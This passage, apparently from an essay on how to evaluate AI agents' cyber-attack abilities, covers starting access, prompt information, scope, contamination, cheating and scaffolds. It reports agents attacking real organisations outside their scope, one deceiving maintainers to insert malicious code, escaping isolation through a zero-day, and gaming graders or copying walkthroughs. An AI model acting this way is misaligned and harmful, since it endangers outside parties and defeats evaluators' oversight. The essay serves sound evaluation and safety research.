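All of these make the product too high. It can also be too low when the averages are taken over many companies, because a company that neglects its public servers may well neglect its internal ones. Suppose half of all companies are careless and half are careful. An agent gets into the careless ones 60% of the time and, once inside, takes over 90% of the time. It never gets into the careful ones, and would take over 10% of the time if it started inside. The average chance of entry is 30% and the average inside rate is 50%, so the product is 15%. The true outside rate is 54% at the careless companies and zero at the careful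 ones, an average of 27%.

Evaluators can avoid these problems by starting some attempts outside the target and others inside the same target. The outside runs measure the whole attack directly, while the inside runs show how the agent handles later stages that it may rarely reach on its own. An evaluator who can only do the inside runs should report their success rate together with the starting point, and should not multiply it into an estimate for the whole attack.

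### Access that nobody meant to grant

An agent can start with more access than the evaluator decided to give it. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes an assessment in which a red team got into a US critical infrastructure organisation through a web shell that another firm had left behind after an earlier security assessment. The red team started outside and had to find the web shell, but someone else had already broken in. The discovery was alarming and useful for the organisation, but it was poor evidence that the red team could break in through the organisation's own weaknesses.

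AI evaluators can make the same kind of mistake. They may leave a working password in a settings file on the agent's machine, or connect that machine to a subnet the agent was supposed to reach only after several steps. The builders of a target also don't know every route through it. For example, in AISI's harder range, Zero Energy, models used attack paths that AISI had not intentionally placed.

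A report should therefore give both the access the evaluator intended and the access that was available. Before the runs, the evaluator can check the available access by listing which machines the agent can reach from its starting position and which passwords and keys are stored there. After the runs, the logs of successful attempts show which access the agent used first. If that differs from the plan, the run is still informative, but it started from a different level of access.

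Earlier runs can also give an agent access or progress that it would not have had from a fresh start. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, reports that one AI model used progress a different model had already made, which saved time and money. CyberScoop reported that, in testing, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reused access tokens (digital keys to an online account) that another agent had left.

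Access left over from earlier runs can greatly inflate a success rate. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of success against a fresh target, and its first success leaves behind a way in that makes every later run succeed. The chance that run i succeeds is then 1 − 0.9ⁱ. Over ten runs, the expected success rate is 41%, about four times the true rate. The confidence interval would also be wrong, since the usual methods assume independent runs.

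Leftovers can also make a target harder. When CISA's team logged in with the old password it had cracked, the system required a new one, and the team chose a strong password. A later attacker who cracked the old password from the same backup file would have found it useless. Similarly, an agent that crashes a server or locks an account may spoil the next run, and a failure in that run would then be weak evidence about the second agent's ability.

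Evaluators can prevent this by resetting the target between runs, usually by restoring every machine from a saved copy. This only resets those machines, so evaluators must separately cancel any tokens for outside services and erase any notes the agent saved in its own workspace. Simultaneous runs each need their own copy of the target. AISI could have stated in one sentence whether it reset the range between attempts, but it doesn't mention this in its three posts on The Last Ones. It very probably did reset the range, since a simulated network is easy to restore.

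Based on what they saw, RAND's researchers warned that if an organisation only partly patches its systems, or does not fully clean up after an intrusion, AI agents may exploit what remains faster and more cheaply than benchmarks suggest. An evaluator could test this by deliberately leaving the remains of an earlier attack in place and listing them as part of the starting access. When runs share a target by accident, only the first starts from the stated position, so the evaluator should count the others separately.

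## What the agent is told about the target

An evaluator can start an agent on the open internet, with no access to the target, and still tell it in the prompt which flaw will let it in. As in penetration testing, a report therefore has to state what the agent was told separately from what access it started with. The table lists the kinds of information evaluators supply, roughly from least to most.

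| Information | What the agent receives | What the evaluator no longer tests |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | An objective, such as taking control of a company's payment system | Choosing an objective |
| Target name | The product, address or machine to attack | Working out what to attack |
| Source code | The program's code, often with a working copy | Learning from outside how the software behaves |
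| Vulnerability description | A text about what is wrong and roughly where, or the patch that fixes it | Finding the flaw |
| Crash or proof of concept | The error report from a crash, or an input that triggers the flaw | Some or all of the work of triggering it |
| Step-by-step questions | A series of questions that leads through the attack | Planning the attack |

These grades are not strictly ordered, because an agent can have a description of the flaw without the source code, or the source code and nothing else. A report should therefore list the items the agent was given and not just name a level.

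Irregular's FrontierCyber suite is near the top of the table. Irregular gives the agent a concrete security objective but plants no flaws and predefines no route. Under these conditions, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones, 39% of the Hard ones and none of the Elite ones.

Even if an agent is told only its goal, the goal can hint that a solution exists. People who set hacking puzzles rarely publish unsolvable ones, so an agent that recognises a puzzle has reason to keep looking when an attacker on a real system might sensibly give up.

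### With and without the published description

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in which only the information given to the agent changed. A one-day vulnerability is a publicly known flaw that some systems have not yet patched. The researchers collected 15 in real software, 14 of them from the CVE database, a public catalogue that gives each flaw a number and a short description. They ran OpenAI's GPT-4 as an agent with a terminal, a browser and web search. It exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) with the description and one (7%) without it.

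Both figures are correct, but the 87% is the share of flaws exploited in at least one of five runs. On average, 40% of runs succeeded.

The natural reading is that GPT-4 could exploit flaws but couldn't find them. Written out,

P(success | no description) = P(finds the flaw) × P(exploits it | found it)

If finding a flaw were as good as being given its description, the last term would be 87%, and GPT-4 would have found about 8% of the flaws. Fang and colleagues found that it had correctly identified five of the 15, or 33%. It exploited only one of those five, but at a rate of 87% it would have exploited about four. That comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4, because it may have identified a flaw in only one of its five runs. At the per-run rate of 40%, it would have exploited two, and with numbers this small, the difference between one and two could easily be chance.

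The description may have helped the agent exploit the flaw as well as find it. GPT-4 took about as many actions without the description (21 on average) as with it (24), although it had much more to do. Fang and colleagues suspected that the agent was reaching the limit on how much text the model could process at once. An agent that fills much of that space with wrong guesses has less left for the exploit.

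### Graded information

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also varies how much the agent is told, in a much larger benchmark of 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. The agent has to produce an input that crashes the unpatched program but not the patched one. At level 0 it receives only the unpatched code. Level 1 adds a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long. Level 2 adds the crash report from a known triggering input, and level 3 adds the patch and the patched code.

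OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws at level 0, 9.4% (141 of 1,507) at level 1, and a much larger share at levels 2 and 3. Adding the description at level 1 therefore multiplied its success rate by less than three, compared with 13 in the GPT-4 test, so readers can't apply a standard discount to scores obtained with a description. The tests used different models, targets and numbers of attempts. CyberGym's tasks also stay hard with the description, because the agent must still construct an input that gets through a large program to the faulty code.

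At level 0, the agent may search for any flaw, but it scores only if it triggers the one that the patch fixed. An input that triggers a different flaw will usually crash the patched version too, which counts as a failure. Wang and colleagues found zero-days among inputs that failed this way. An evaluator who withholds the description therefore has to decide and report whether triggering a different flaw counts as success.

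GPT-5 had the best level 1 score in the 2025 paper, 22% on a subset of 300 flaws. Models have improved a good deal since. According to *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (November 2026), frontier agents solve some of the flaws in CyberGym's recommended ten-task subset most of the time.

The same paper uses level 1, arguing that it is the most realistic and that levels 2 and 3 leak parts of the solution. Wang and colleagues defend level 3 as realistic too, because attackers routinely study new patches to work out what they fix. A developer with a bug report is at level 1 and a criminal who reads patches on the day they appear is at level 3, but neither has to find the flaw. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) later extended the approach to 920 flaws and tests whether agents can find a flaw, trigger it and write a patch.

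Evaluators often shorten this information to "zero-day" or "one-day", but the labels are too loose to replace a list of what the agent was told. In the GPT-4 test, "one-day" meant that the agent received a published description of the flaw, while in CyberGym it means that the agent receives the patch as well. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) uses the labels for two settings with the same 40 publicly known web-application flaws. The agent receives a description of the flaw only in the one-day setting. A success in the zero-day setting is evidence that the agent didn't need the description in its prompt, but only weak evidence that it can find flaws nobody has reported.

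CVE-Bench has also become outdated quickly. Early agents exploited at most 13% of its tasks, according to *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026). By September 2026, OpenAI had dropped CVE-Bench from its cyber evaluations because scores were too close to the maximum to be useful.

### Guiding questions

Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from CTF competitions, has two modes. In the unguided mode, the agent receives the task and must return the flag. In the guided mode, it also answers a series of questions, such as which files contain the account credentials, and receives the next question after each correct answer. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, call this an implicit guidance mechanism and argue that it inherently alters the performance being studied.

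The agent learns from the question about credentials that they are in a file and that it needs them at this point. When the next question arrives, the agent also knows that its last answer was correct, so it is less likely to build on a mistake. Modest help of this kind compounds over a long task. In an invented example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing each of four steps gets the flag in 6% of runs. If the questions raise each chance to 80%, it gets the flag in 41%. An agent that needs many steps will usually gain more from guidance than its improvement on any one step suggests.

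The argument for guiding questions is that a flag doesn't measure partial progress. An agent that stops one step short of the flag scores zero, the same as one that never got started, and on a hard benchmark most scores may be zero. Happe and Cito accept this and recommend sub-tasks for fine-grained analysis. But evaluators can measure partial progress without asking the agent anything. Happe and Cito advise them to define each sub-task by its result, so that software can detect it during the run. Defining it by the expected command works less well, because an agent may use a newer tool than the evaluator had in mind.

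Guided and unguided scores therefore need separate columns in a report. The unguided score is evidence of what the agent can do alone, and the guided score of which steps it can manage once someone else has broken the problem down. On Cybench, the distinction now matters less for the strongest models. Claude Mythos Preview scored 100%, according to Rathod's (2026) account of Anthropic's system card, which leaves no failures to analyse.

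### ExploitBench

Lee and Brumley designed ExploitBench to measure partial progress without guiding questions. It consists of 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw the agent receives:

- the flaw's identifier and a short description
- the patch that fixes it
- the source code, with its history up to the fix
- working copies of the vulnerable and the fixed versions

The agent doesn't receive a proof of concept. Grading software checks for 16 results, from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the program run any code.

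The patch shows the agent where to look, so the agent never has to find the flaw. In the main test, all nine models reached the patched code for at least 38 of the 41 flaws, and Lee and Brumley therefore treat this result as a baseline.

Some tasks also give the agent more than the list suggests. Many of the patches include a test that triggers the flaw, which amounts to a simple proof of concept. Lee and Brumley considered removing these tests but left the patches whole. The prompt also documents the grader's functions, whose names reveal the usual intermediate goals of a V8 exploit. A specialist would already know those goals, but the documentation may guide a weaker agent a little, as Cybench's questions do.

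Even with this much information, exploiting the flaws was still hard in May 2026. None of the eight publicly available models achieved arbitrary code execution in the main test. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, achieved it for 18 of the 41 flaws.

ExploitGym, a related benchmark that OpenAI also uses, gives the agent one thing that ExploitBench does not, an input that already triggers the flaw. Astra nevertheless scored 42% on ExploitGym and 100% on ExploitBench, so the amount of information supplied is not enough to predict which benchmark will have the higher score. ExploitGym also covers software besides V8, including the Linux kernel, and its judge rejects an exploit that relies on a different flaw from the intended one.

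### From 100% to 39%

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, confirms that OpenAI measured Astra at 100.0% on ExploitBench and 39.0% on a newer version, "ExploitBench (June–August 2026)". Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% and 5.5%. OpenAI built the new version because of concerns about contamination from the training data, and it contains 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended.

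The two versions of the benchmark are easy to confuse. Veiseh (2026), the chief executive of the security vendor MindFort, says Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of 20 high-severity flaws across 13 Chrome releases. That describes the new version, on which Astra scored 39%.

Memorisation of the old flaws probably contributed to Astra's 61-point fall, although the fall alone doesn't prove it. Astra earned full credit on the task it solved by recalling a different published flaw. To guard against copying, Lee and Brumley's grader changes the layout of the program's memory between rounds, and 429 submissions that relied on fixed addresses earned nothing. Changing the layout stops an agent from reusing an old exploit unchanged, but not from remembering how it worked.

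The two versions also differ in ways unrelated to memory. The new flaws may be harder, and OpenAI warns that some may not permit code execution, in which case no model could reach 100%. The agent also has to attack official Chrome releases as well as standalone V8. Limits on effort affect scores too. OpenAI attributes Sol's 5.5% to a cap of 300 turns and reports 11.5% for similar settings with fewer limits.

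The scoring seems to have changed as well. On the original version, OpenAI gives a flaw full credit if any of five attempts achieves arbitrary code execution, so 100% means that every flaw was exploited at least once in five attempts. The 39.0% can't have been scored this way, because with 20 flaws the result would be a multiple of 5%, so it is presumably an average over all attempts. In that case, the best-of-five score for the new flaws could be as low as 40%, if Astra exploits eight of the 20 almost every time and never the others. It would be about 92% if every flaw had the same 39% chance per attempt (1 − 0.61⁵). The change in scoring might therefore explain most of the gap or almost none of it.

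OpenAI could narrow this down by publishing both results under both scoring rules. Separating the effect of memory from the effect of difficulty would take more work. A model whose training ended before any of the 61 flaws became public would show how much harder the new flaws are, but it would probably score close to zero on both versions.

39% is the figure to cite for claims about newly published flaws. The result also shows that Astra's skill is not only memory, since Astra exploited flaws that became public after its training data ended, and found and used two zero-days in the process.

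### Contamination as undeclared information

Contamination belongs with the other information conditions because it can give the agent the same information as a line in the prompt. If a model has memorised a published account of how to break a target, the agent works with a full description of the flaw even when the evaluator gives it only a goal, yet the report would still describe the test as goal-only. Web search can have the same effect, since an agent may look the answer up.

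The usual check for memorization compares the agent's results on flaws made public before the model's training data ended with its results on flaws made public afterwards. In the GPT-4 test, the agent exploited nine of the 11 later flaws (82%) when it had the description, close to its overall rate of 87%. Wang and colleagues made the comparison for four models on CyberGym and found no statistically significant difference. Three of the models did about equally well on both groups. GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% of the earlier flaws and 5.6% of the later ones, but with only eight successes among the 142 later flaws, the comparison could easily miss a real effect. The Level 0 results are more reassuring, because memory should help most when the prompt contains no description. At that level, GPT-4.1 reproduced five of the 142 later flaws (3.5%), the same as its rate for the whole benchmark.

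Dates are an incomplete safeguard because, as Happe and Cito point out, research on a flaw, or an exploit for it, may circulate before the flaw has a CVE entry. They recommend that builders randomise the user names, passwords and file paths in a test and include "canaries", distinctive strings that make it easier to detect whether a benchmark has entered a model's training data. Randomising these details stops a model from using a memorised password, but it could still use a memorised method. Testing on new software is a stronger remedy. SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, uses 19 privately developed programs. Astra solved 88% of the benchmark's tasks in a single attempt.

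Memorised knowledge inflates the score if the claim is about new flaws, but it is part of the ability in question if the claim is that an agent can exploit old ones. Many organisations run old, unpatched software, and someone who uses a model to attack it benefits from what the model has read. Lee and Brumley make a similar point when they compare the recall of techniques in their runs to the way a human researcher works. The zero-day route to OpenAI's Critical threshold is about new flaws, so the 100% on ExploitBench is weak evidence that a model meets it.

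A report should print the prompt in full where that is safe. Fang and colleagues withheld theirs from the public version of their paper for ethical reasons and offered it on request. In either case the main text needs one sentence that covers what the agent received, what it did not receive and what it may already have known. For Astra on ExploitBench, with the dates filled in, that sentence would be:

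> In every run, the agent received the flaw's identifier and description, the patch, the source code with its history up to the fix, documentation of the grading functions, and working copies of the vulnerable and fixed versions. It received no proof of concept, apart from tests contained in some patches. The flaws became public between [date] and [date], and the model's training data ends in [month and year]. In at least one task, the model succeeded by recalling a different published flaw.

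## What the agent may attack and what it can reach

Whatever an evaluator tells an agent about its target, the agent also needs to know which systems it has permission to attack. The word "scope" can refer to that permission, to the systems the agent can physically contact, or to the parts of an attack that the test examines. These are different conditions, and a report needs a term for each:

- Authorised scope is the set of systems and actions that the evaluator told the agent it may include in its attack.
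- Technical reach is the set of systems that the network lets the agent contact, whether or not anyone intended it.
- Coverage is the set of attack stages that the test exercises.

Suppose an evaluator builds a network of four machines, gives the agent an ordinary employee's account and hides the flag on the file server.

| Machine | May the agent attack it? | Can the agent reach it? | Does the task require attacking it? |
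|---|---|---|---|
| Web server | Yes | Yes | No, because the agent already has an account |
| File server | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Payroll database | Yes | No, because of a mistake in the firewall settings | No |
| Backup server | No | Yes | No |

Scope and reach each contain three machines, but not the same three. Coverage is narrower, since the agent only has to find the file server and gain administrator rights on it. The payroll database is in scope, but the agent can't reach it, so a reader who knew only the scope would think the agent had a chance at it and failed. The agent can also reach the backup server, which is out of scope. If that server holds a copy of the flag, the agent can take the flag from a machine it had no permission to attack, and software that checks only the string will record a success.

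Evaluators may also intend a boundary that they never write into the prompt. Penetration testers have signed rules of engagement that define what they may attack, but an agent usually has only its instructions. A report should therefore quote the scope statement as the agent received it.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 AISI compared a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and deceived people to win approval for it. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

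According to OpenAI (2026), whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models, AISI's scope statement in the prompt identified the range networks the agents could attack and named several systems they could not. AISI had also given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It intended attacks to stay inside the range, but it gave the agents no rule about how they could use the internet.

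Some of the prompts also contained a mistake that led agents to wrongly conclude that no solution existed within the scope. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break the rules, though agents also left the scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. A week before it detected the incident, AISI described a similar case in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. A misconfiguration had made a task impossible, and a model used an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

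The scores from the July exercise are not all equally reliable. Most of the 112 runs without unsanctioned actions are still evidence of what an agent can do with open internet access. A failure under a faulty prompt is weak evidence of inability. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the security alert, so any run still in progress was unfinished rather than failed. Later agents found and used accounts and other material that one agent had left on a public site, so their runs didn't start fresh.

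The same leftovers make it hard to compare how often the models took unsanctioned actions. Claude Mythos 5 took them in nine of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44 combined runs. But most of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent, so the nine runs are not independent observations.

In Anthropic's cases, the models were misinformed about what they could reach. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 runs, which found six in which a Claude model broke into the real systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic had told the models in every case that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected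 to the internet. Irregular, the firm that built the environments, acknowledges in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it did not intend the connection. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

In one of these evaluations, the invented target company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one and attacked it in four runs. The model recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise because the name matched and the network allowed the connection. OpenAI reported the same kind of mix-up in another of Irregular's tests, in which an OpenAI model broke into a real website whose address matched a fictional target's name.

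Anthropic initially thought that a clear scope statement would probably have kept its models off the internet. Its later experiments support this for Opus 4.7, which went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers replayed parts of the run with added clues that the attack was unauthorised. But in a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. AISI's agents also had a list of forbidden systems. A scope statement lets readers judge what counts as a breach, but testers cannot rely on it to prevent one. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) warns testers not to depend solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

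The scores from Anthropic's seven runs are worth very little as measurements of the intended task. Nobody had hidden a flag on the real companies' servers, so an agent could break into one and still score zero. The break-ins show that the models could compromise weakly protected organisations, but evaluators did not choose those targets or record their defences, and they could not responsibly repeat the attempts.

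Runs without a serious incident may matter more for published scores. If an agent that Anthropic believed to be offline had looked up a published solution, it would have raised its score without harming anyone. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents of similar severity, but this doesn't rule out such lookups, because they would be less severe.

Agents can also extend their reach during a run. The OpenAI models that compromised Hugging Face started in an isolated environment and escaped through a zero-day. A list of what an agent can contact at the start is therefore only a minimum. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) recommends that evaluators list an agent's network exits and test them before the run. Such a test would probably have exposed the open connection in Irregular's environments. Reports could also give the test's date and result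 instead of saying "the agent was offline".

### Solutions the evaluator did not intend

An agent can stay on permitted machines and still score points without using the skill the evaluator wanted to measure. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, call it cheating when a model exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how its builders implemented it. They distinguish solution contamination, in which the agent finds information that reveals the answer, from grader gaming, in which it meets the scoring software's criteria without doing the intended work.

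Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's old evaluation logs with an AI transcript-analysis tool. They found that agents had succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of Cybench logs, in some cases by searching the internet for flags and walkthroughs. The figure was 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, because agents had crashed the target server with a generic denial-of-service attack instead of exploiting the specified flaw. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the rates were 0.1% for solution contamination and 0.2% for grader gaming.

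These percentages are shares of all logs, not of successes. If agents succeed in 10% of all runs on a benchmark, and succeed by cheating in 4.8% of all runs, nearly half of the successes are false.

The difference in denominators also affects comparisons with later work. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 offensive cyber tasks and found that 37.1% of passes involved cheating, which he contrasts with CAISI's 0.3%. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but models solved only 26.1% of tasks without cheating. The difference, 15.4% of all runs, is the figure to compare with CAISI's, and it is still about 50 times as high. CAISI's number is a lower bound from older logs, and the models, tasks and prompts also differed, so the gap doesn't measure how much models have changed.

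AISI defines cheating as going outside the task's scope or breaking an explicit rule to reach the goal by a shortcut, and it counts failed attempts. All five models in its July study cheated. The Decoder reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated those results. Asking the models about their cheating is a poor substitute for this review, because they described it as wrong less than half the time.

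CAISI's own prompts had contributed to the problem. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that some rules were missing, such as a ban on looking up Cybench flags, and others were too broad. The old CVE-Bench prompt limited agents to the files they received, although CAISI considered it reasonable for them to download the target's source code, as human researchers often do. The new prompt allows the download, forbids research on the flaw itself and warns that causing the required outcome by any other means will count as a failure.

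Clearer rules also improved the transcript review, because the AI reviewers raised fewer false alarms. CAISI has several other recommendations for the review:

- Give the reviewing models each task's intended solution, so that they can recognise a departure from it.
- Begin with criteria that flag too much, and have people check the flagged transcripts.
- Combine the judgements of several reviewing models.
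- Publish the transcripts where possible, and otherwise the test settings and the method of review.

In Kouremetis's study, rules alone reduced cheating but did not end it. Under the strictest of three prompts, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the evaluation's own infrastructure. Four models cheated more after receiving an anti-cheating prompt. The study's 1,518 runs include only one for each combination of model, task and prompt, so an increase in a single model is based on at most 23 runs per prompt and could be due to chance.

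### Scoring an unintended success

Suppose an agent makes 20 attempts at a task. It solves six properly, gets the flag in four by finding a published walkthrough, and fails ten. The evaluator can report three different success rates:

| Treatment of the four runs | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| Void them and score them as failures | 6 of 20 | 30% |
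| Void them and discard the runs | 6 of 16 | 38% |

The argument for counting them is that criminals don't follow an evaluator's rules. An agent that gets in through a password the builders left behind by accident has done something that would work against a real company with the same weakness. That argument doesn't apply to the walkthrough, since nobody publishes one for a particular company's network, or to a flag copied from the scoring software.

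Voiding makes comparisons between models fairer. As CAISI points out, if some models are more likely than others to ignore or exploit ambiguous rules, the scores partly reflect that tendency. Scoring the runs as failures assumes that the agent couldn't have solved the task without the shortcut, when it might have. Discarding them instead assumes that the agent would have solved those tasks as often as the rest. It may well have looked for a shortcut because it was stuck, in which case 38% is too high. CAISI suggests discarding the runs when violations are rare and automatically scoring them as failures when violations are common.

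Reporting the two kinds of success separately, as 30% by permitted means and 20% by the walkthrough, lets readers calculate any of the other figures. It takes more work, because somebody has to classify every success, and some will be hard to classify. It is still the best choice for a published result, with the 30% as the headline figure. Developers deciding whether a model is dangerous have reason to do more, because 30% may understate its ability. They can remove the walkthrough and rerun those attempts to see how many the agent solves without it.

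Whichever treatment evaluators choose, they need to exclude only the successes that broke a rule, and not every success they didn't expect. A range without a planted attack path, such as AISI's Zero Energy, tests whether the agent can find an unplanned route within the scope. An attack on an outside organisation should never earn credit, even if it leads to the flag. The evaluator should report it as an incident and give the number of affected runs next to the score.

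### Internet access before and after October 2026

Internet access can raise an agent's score by giving it resources that real attackers also have. In CAISI's evaluations, agents mostly used the internet to install software, and on cyber tasks they also consulted documentation and a database of factorised numbers that helps with cryptography puzzles. Some security experts quoted in Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) argue that cutting models off from the internet may make their true capabilities harder to understand. But internet access can also inflate scores by letting agents find walkthroughs, and it lets them reach people who never agreed to take part.

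A benchmark's name doesn't show which setting an evaluator used. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without, and learned of the difference only by reading other evaluators' transcripts. It now runs coding evaluations offline, while its cyber evaluations allow software installation and access to a list of approved sites.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened its controls on internet access and could resume most testing. Open internet access had been standard on its cyber ranges, so the agents that attacked The Last Ones in the spring presumably had it.

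A lower score on the same range after October could therefore mean that the model is weaker, that it lacks a tool it would have downloaded, or that it has lost a shortcut. An unchanged score could mean that the model improved but the restrictions cancelled out the gain. AISI also introduced real-time monitoring and redesigned its evaluations, and it had promised to check that each task is solvable by its intended route. Repairing an impossible task should raise a score that blocked actions may have lowered. Because several conditions changed together, comparing scores from before and after cannot isolate the effect of any one of them.

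A large difference between models can still be informative when their access may have differed. In December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If only Sol had had open internet access, the gap would be more impressive. A smaller difference, such as 6 in 10 against 4 in 10, could be due to unequal access.

AISI could measure the effect of the new controls by running a model it tested before October on The Last Ones under both settings, keeping everything else the same and closely monitoring the open setting. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 60% to 40%, at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 97 runs per setting. At up to 100 million tokens a run, that could take 19 billion tokens. Comparing the average number of steps completed would probably require fewer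 runs.

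## Tools, model settings and effort

Two evaluators can give the same model the same target, prompt and permissions and still get different scores, because each also has to choose the software around the model, the model's settings and when to stop a run.

The scaffold, which many authors call a harness, may do no more than execute the model's commands and return the output. A larger one may also contain:

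- attack tools, such as a network scanner or a library of published exploits
- ready-made modules that carry out a whole stage of an attack when the model calls them
- memory management, such as a summary that replaces older parts of the run when the model's working space fills up
- subagents, sometimes under a stronger model that does the planning

Evaluators can record most of this automatically. The software in *Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026) logs its tool versions, a digital fingerprint of its control scripts, and the tokens and time used in each phase. AISI's free software package *Inspect Cyber* uses two configuration files to define an evaluation, so publishing them would disclose much of the set-up.

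### A small model and nine planted flaws

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, measured how much of one result came from the scaffold. They wrote a C program of about 550 lines and planted nine flaws in it, each of a different type. The attacker was a pipeline in which seven agents worked over three rounds. It was built around a model small enough to run on a laptop, with 1.2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

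The full pipeline had two phases:

1. Source analysis: fixed text patterns and specialised searches picked out suspicious code. The model also cited lines that it found suspicious, and a further layer of code sorted the findings into standard categories of flaw.
2. Fuzzing, which means feeding a program many inputs to make it fail: the researchers wrote the first inputs by hand and the model produced variations. AddressSanitizer, a standard tool for catching memory errors, detected the crashes.

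The researchers then switched off the text patterns, the handwritten inputs and the sorting layer, and scored the model's own work in two ways.

| Set-up | What counted as finding a flaw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | A finding from either phase | 9 of 9 |
| Model without the handcrafted parts | The model cites a source line that contains the flaw | 2 of 9 |
| Model without the handcrafted parts | An input written by the model crashes the program | 0 of 9 |

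The zero slightly understates the model's performance. One of the flaws was a hard-coded password, which cannot crash a program, so no model could have scored nine by that measure. Nine against two is the fairer comparison, but the model identified the right type of flaw for only one of the two it found, and some of the inputs it wrote contained placeholder text or cut-off commands.

Riegler and colleagues also traced each of the nine finds to a part of the pipeline. Fuzzing found seven, mostly from the handwritten inputs, and a search for risky arithmetic found the eighth. The ninth was the hard-coded password, which the model cited but a conventional search had also found. On this breakdown, the model added nothing to the total. Running the pipeline without the model would test that directly. If the score stayed at nine, the experiment would demonstrate what text patterns and fuzzing can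 find.

The researchers acknowledge that the 9 of 9 is also weak evidence about other programs, because they developed the pipeline through five versions against the same nine flaws. One early version scored 100% by reading the names of the flaw types in the program's comments. The unaided result is uncertain too, since the same configuration could find anywhere from zero to four flaws by citation in different runs, though even four is far below nine. Reporting that "a 1.2-billion-parameter model found all nine vulnerabilities" would credit the model with work done by ordinary security tools.

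### High-level commands for network attacks

A stronger model can do more of the work and still depend heavily on its scaffold. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines and attacked them with Claude Sonnet 4 in two scaffolds. In one, the model received a prompt that the researchers had prepared with an expert, and wrote ordinary shell commands. In the other, Incalmo, it chose among five high-level tasks: scan a network, search a machine for information, move to another machine, escalate privileges and copy data out. Software without a language model then carried out each task, using a library of known exploits.

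The model captured a key machine or data set in 3 of the 40 networks with shell commands and in 37 with Incalmo. A network counted as a success if the model captured at least one such asset in at least one of five trials. With Incalmo, the model succeeded in all five trials on 28 networks and captured every key asset on nine.

Further tests on ten of the networks help explain the difference. Singer and colleagues replaced the five tasks with 19 smaller actions, such as reading a file or running a particular exploit. With these actions, none of the ten models they tested succeeded on any network. The models needed software that combined the small actions into complete steps, not just a supply of exploits.

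The model mattered as well. Caldera, an attack tool with over 1,000 actions and no language model, made little progress on the same ten networks. That comparison is rough, because Caldera also lacks Incalmo's services for tracking the network and suggesting attack routes. When the researchers had Claude Sonnet 3.5 both plan the attack and carry out every task, it failed on all three networks they tried. The evidence therefore supports the claim that these models could direct an attack whose steps other software performed.

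The 37 is the more relevant figure for assessing the danger, because Incalmo is open source and an attacker could download it. However, the same team built the tool and the networks, and the exploit library covers flaws that the team planted, such as a well-known one in Apache Struts. The advantage might be smaller on networks with other flaws. The 3, which is the result with shell commands, is more useful for comparing the models' own hacking skills.

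### Weak scaffolds

An evaluator who avoids all such help may instead understate the model's ability. Elicitation means trying to draw out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools, memory or further training.

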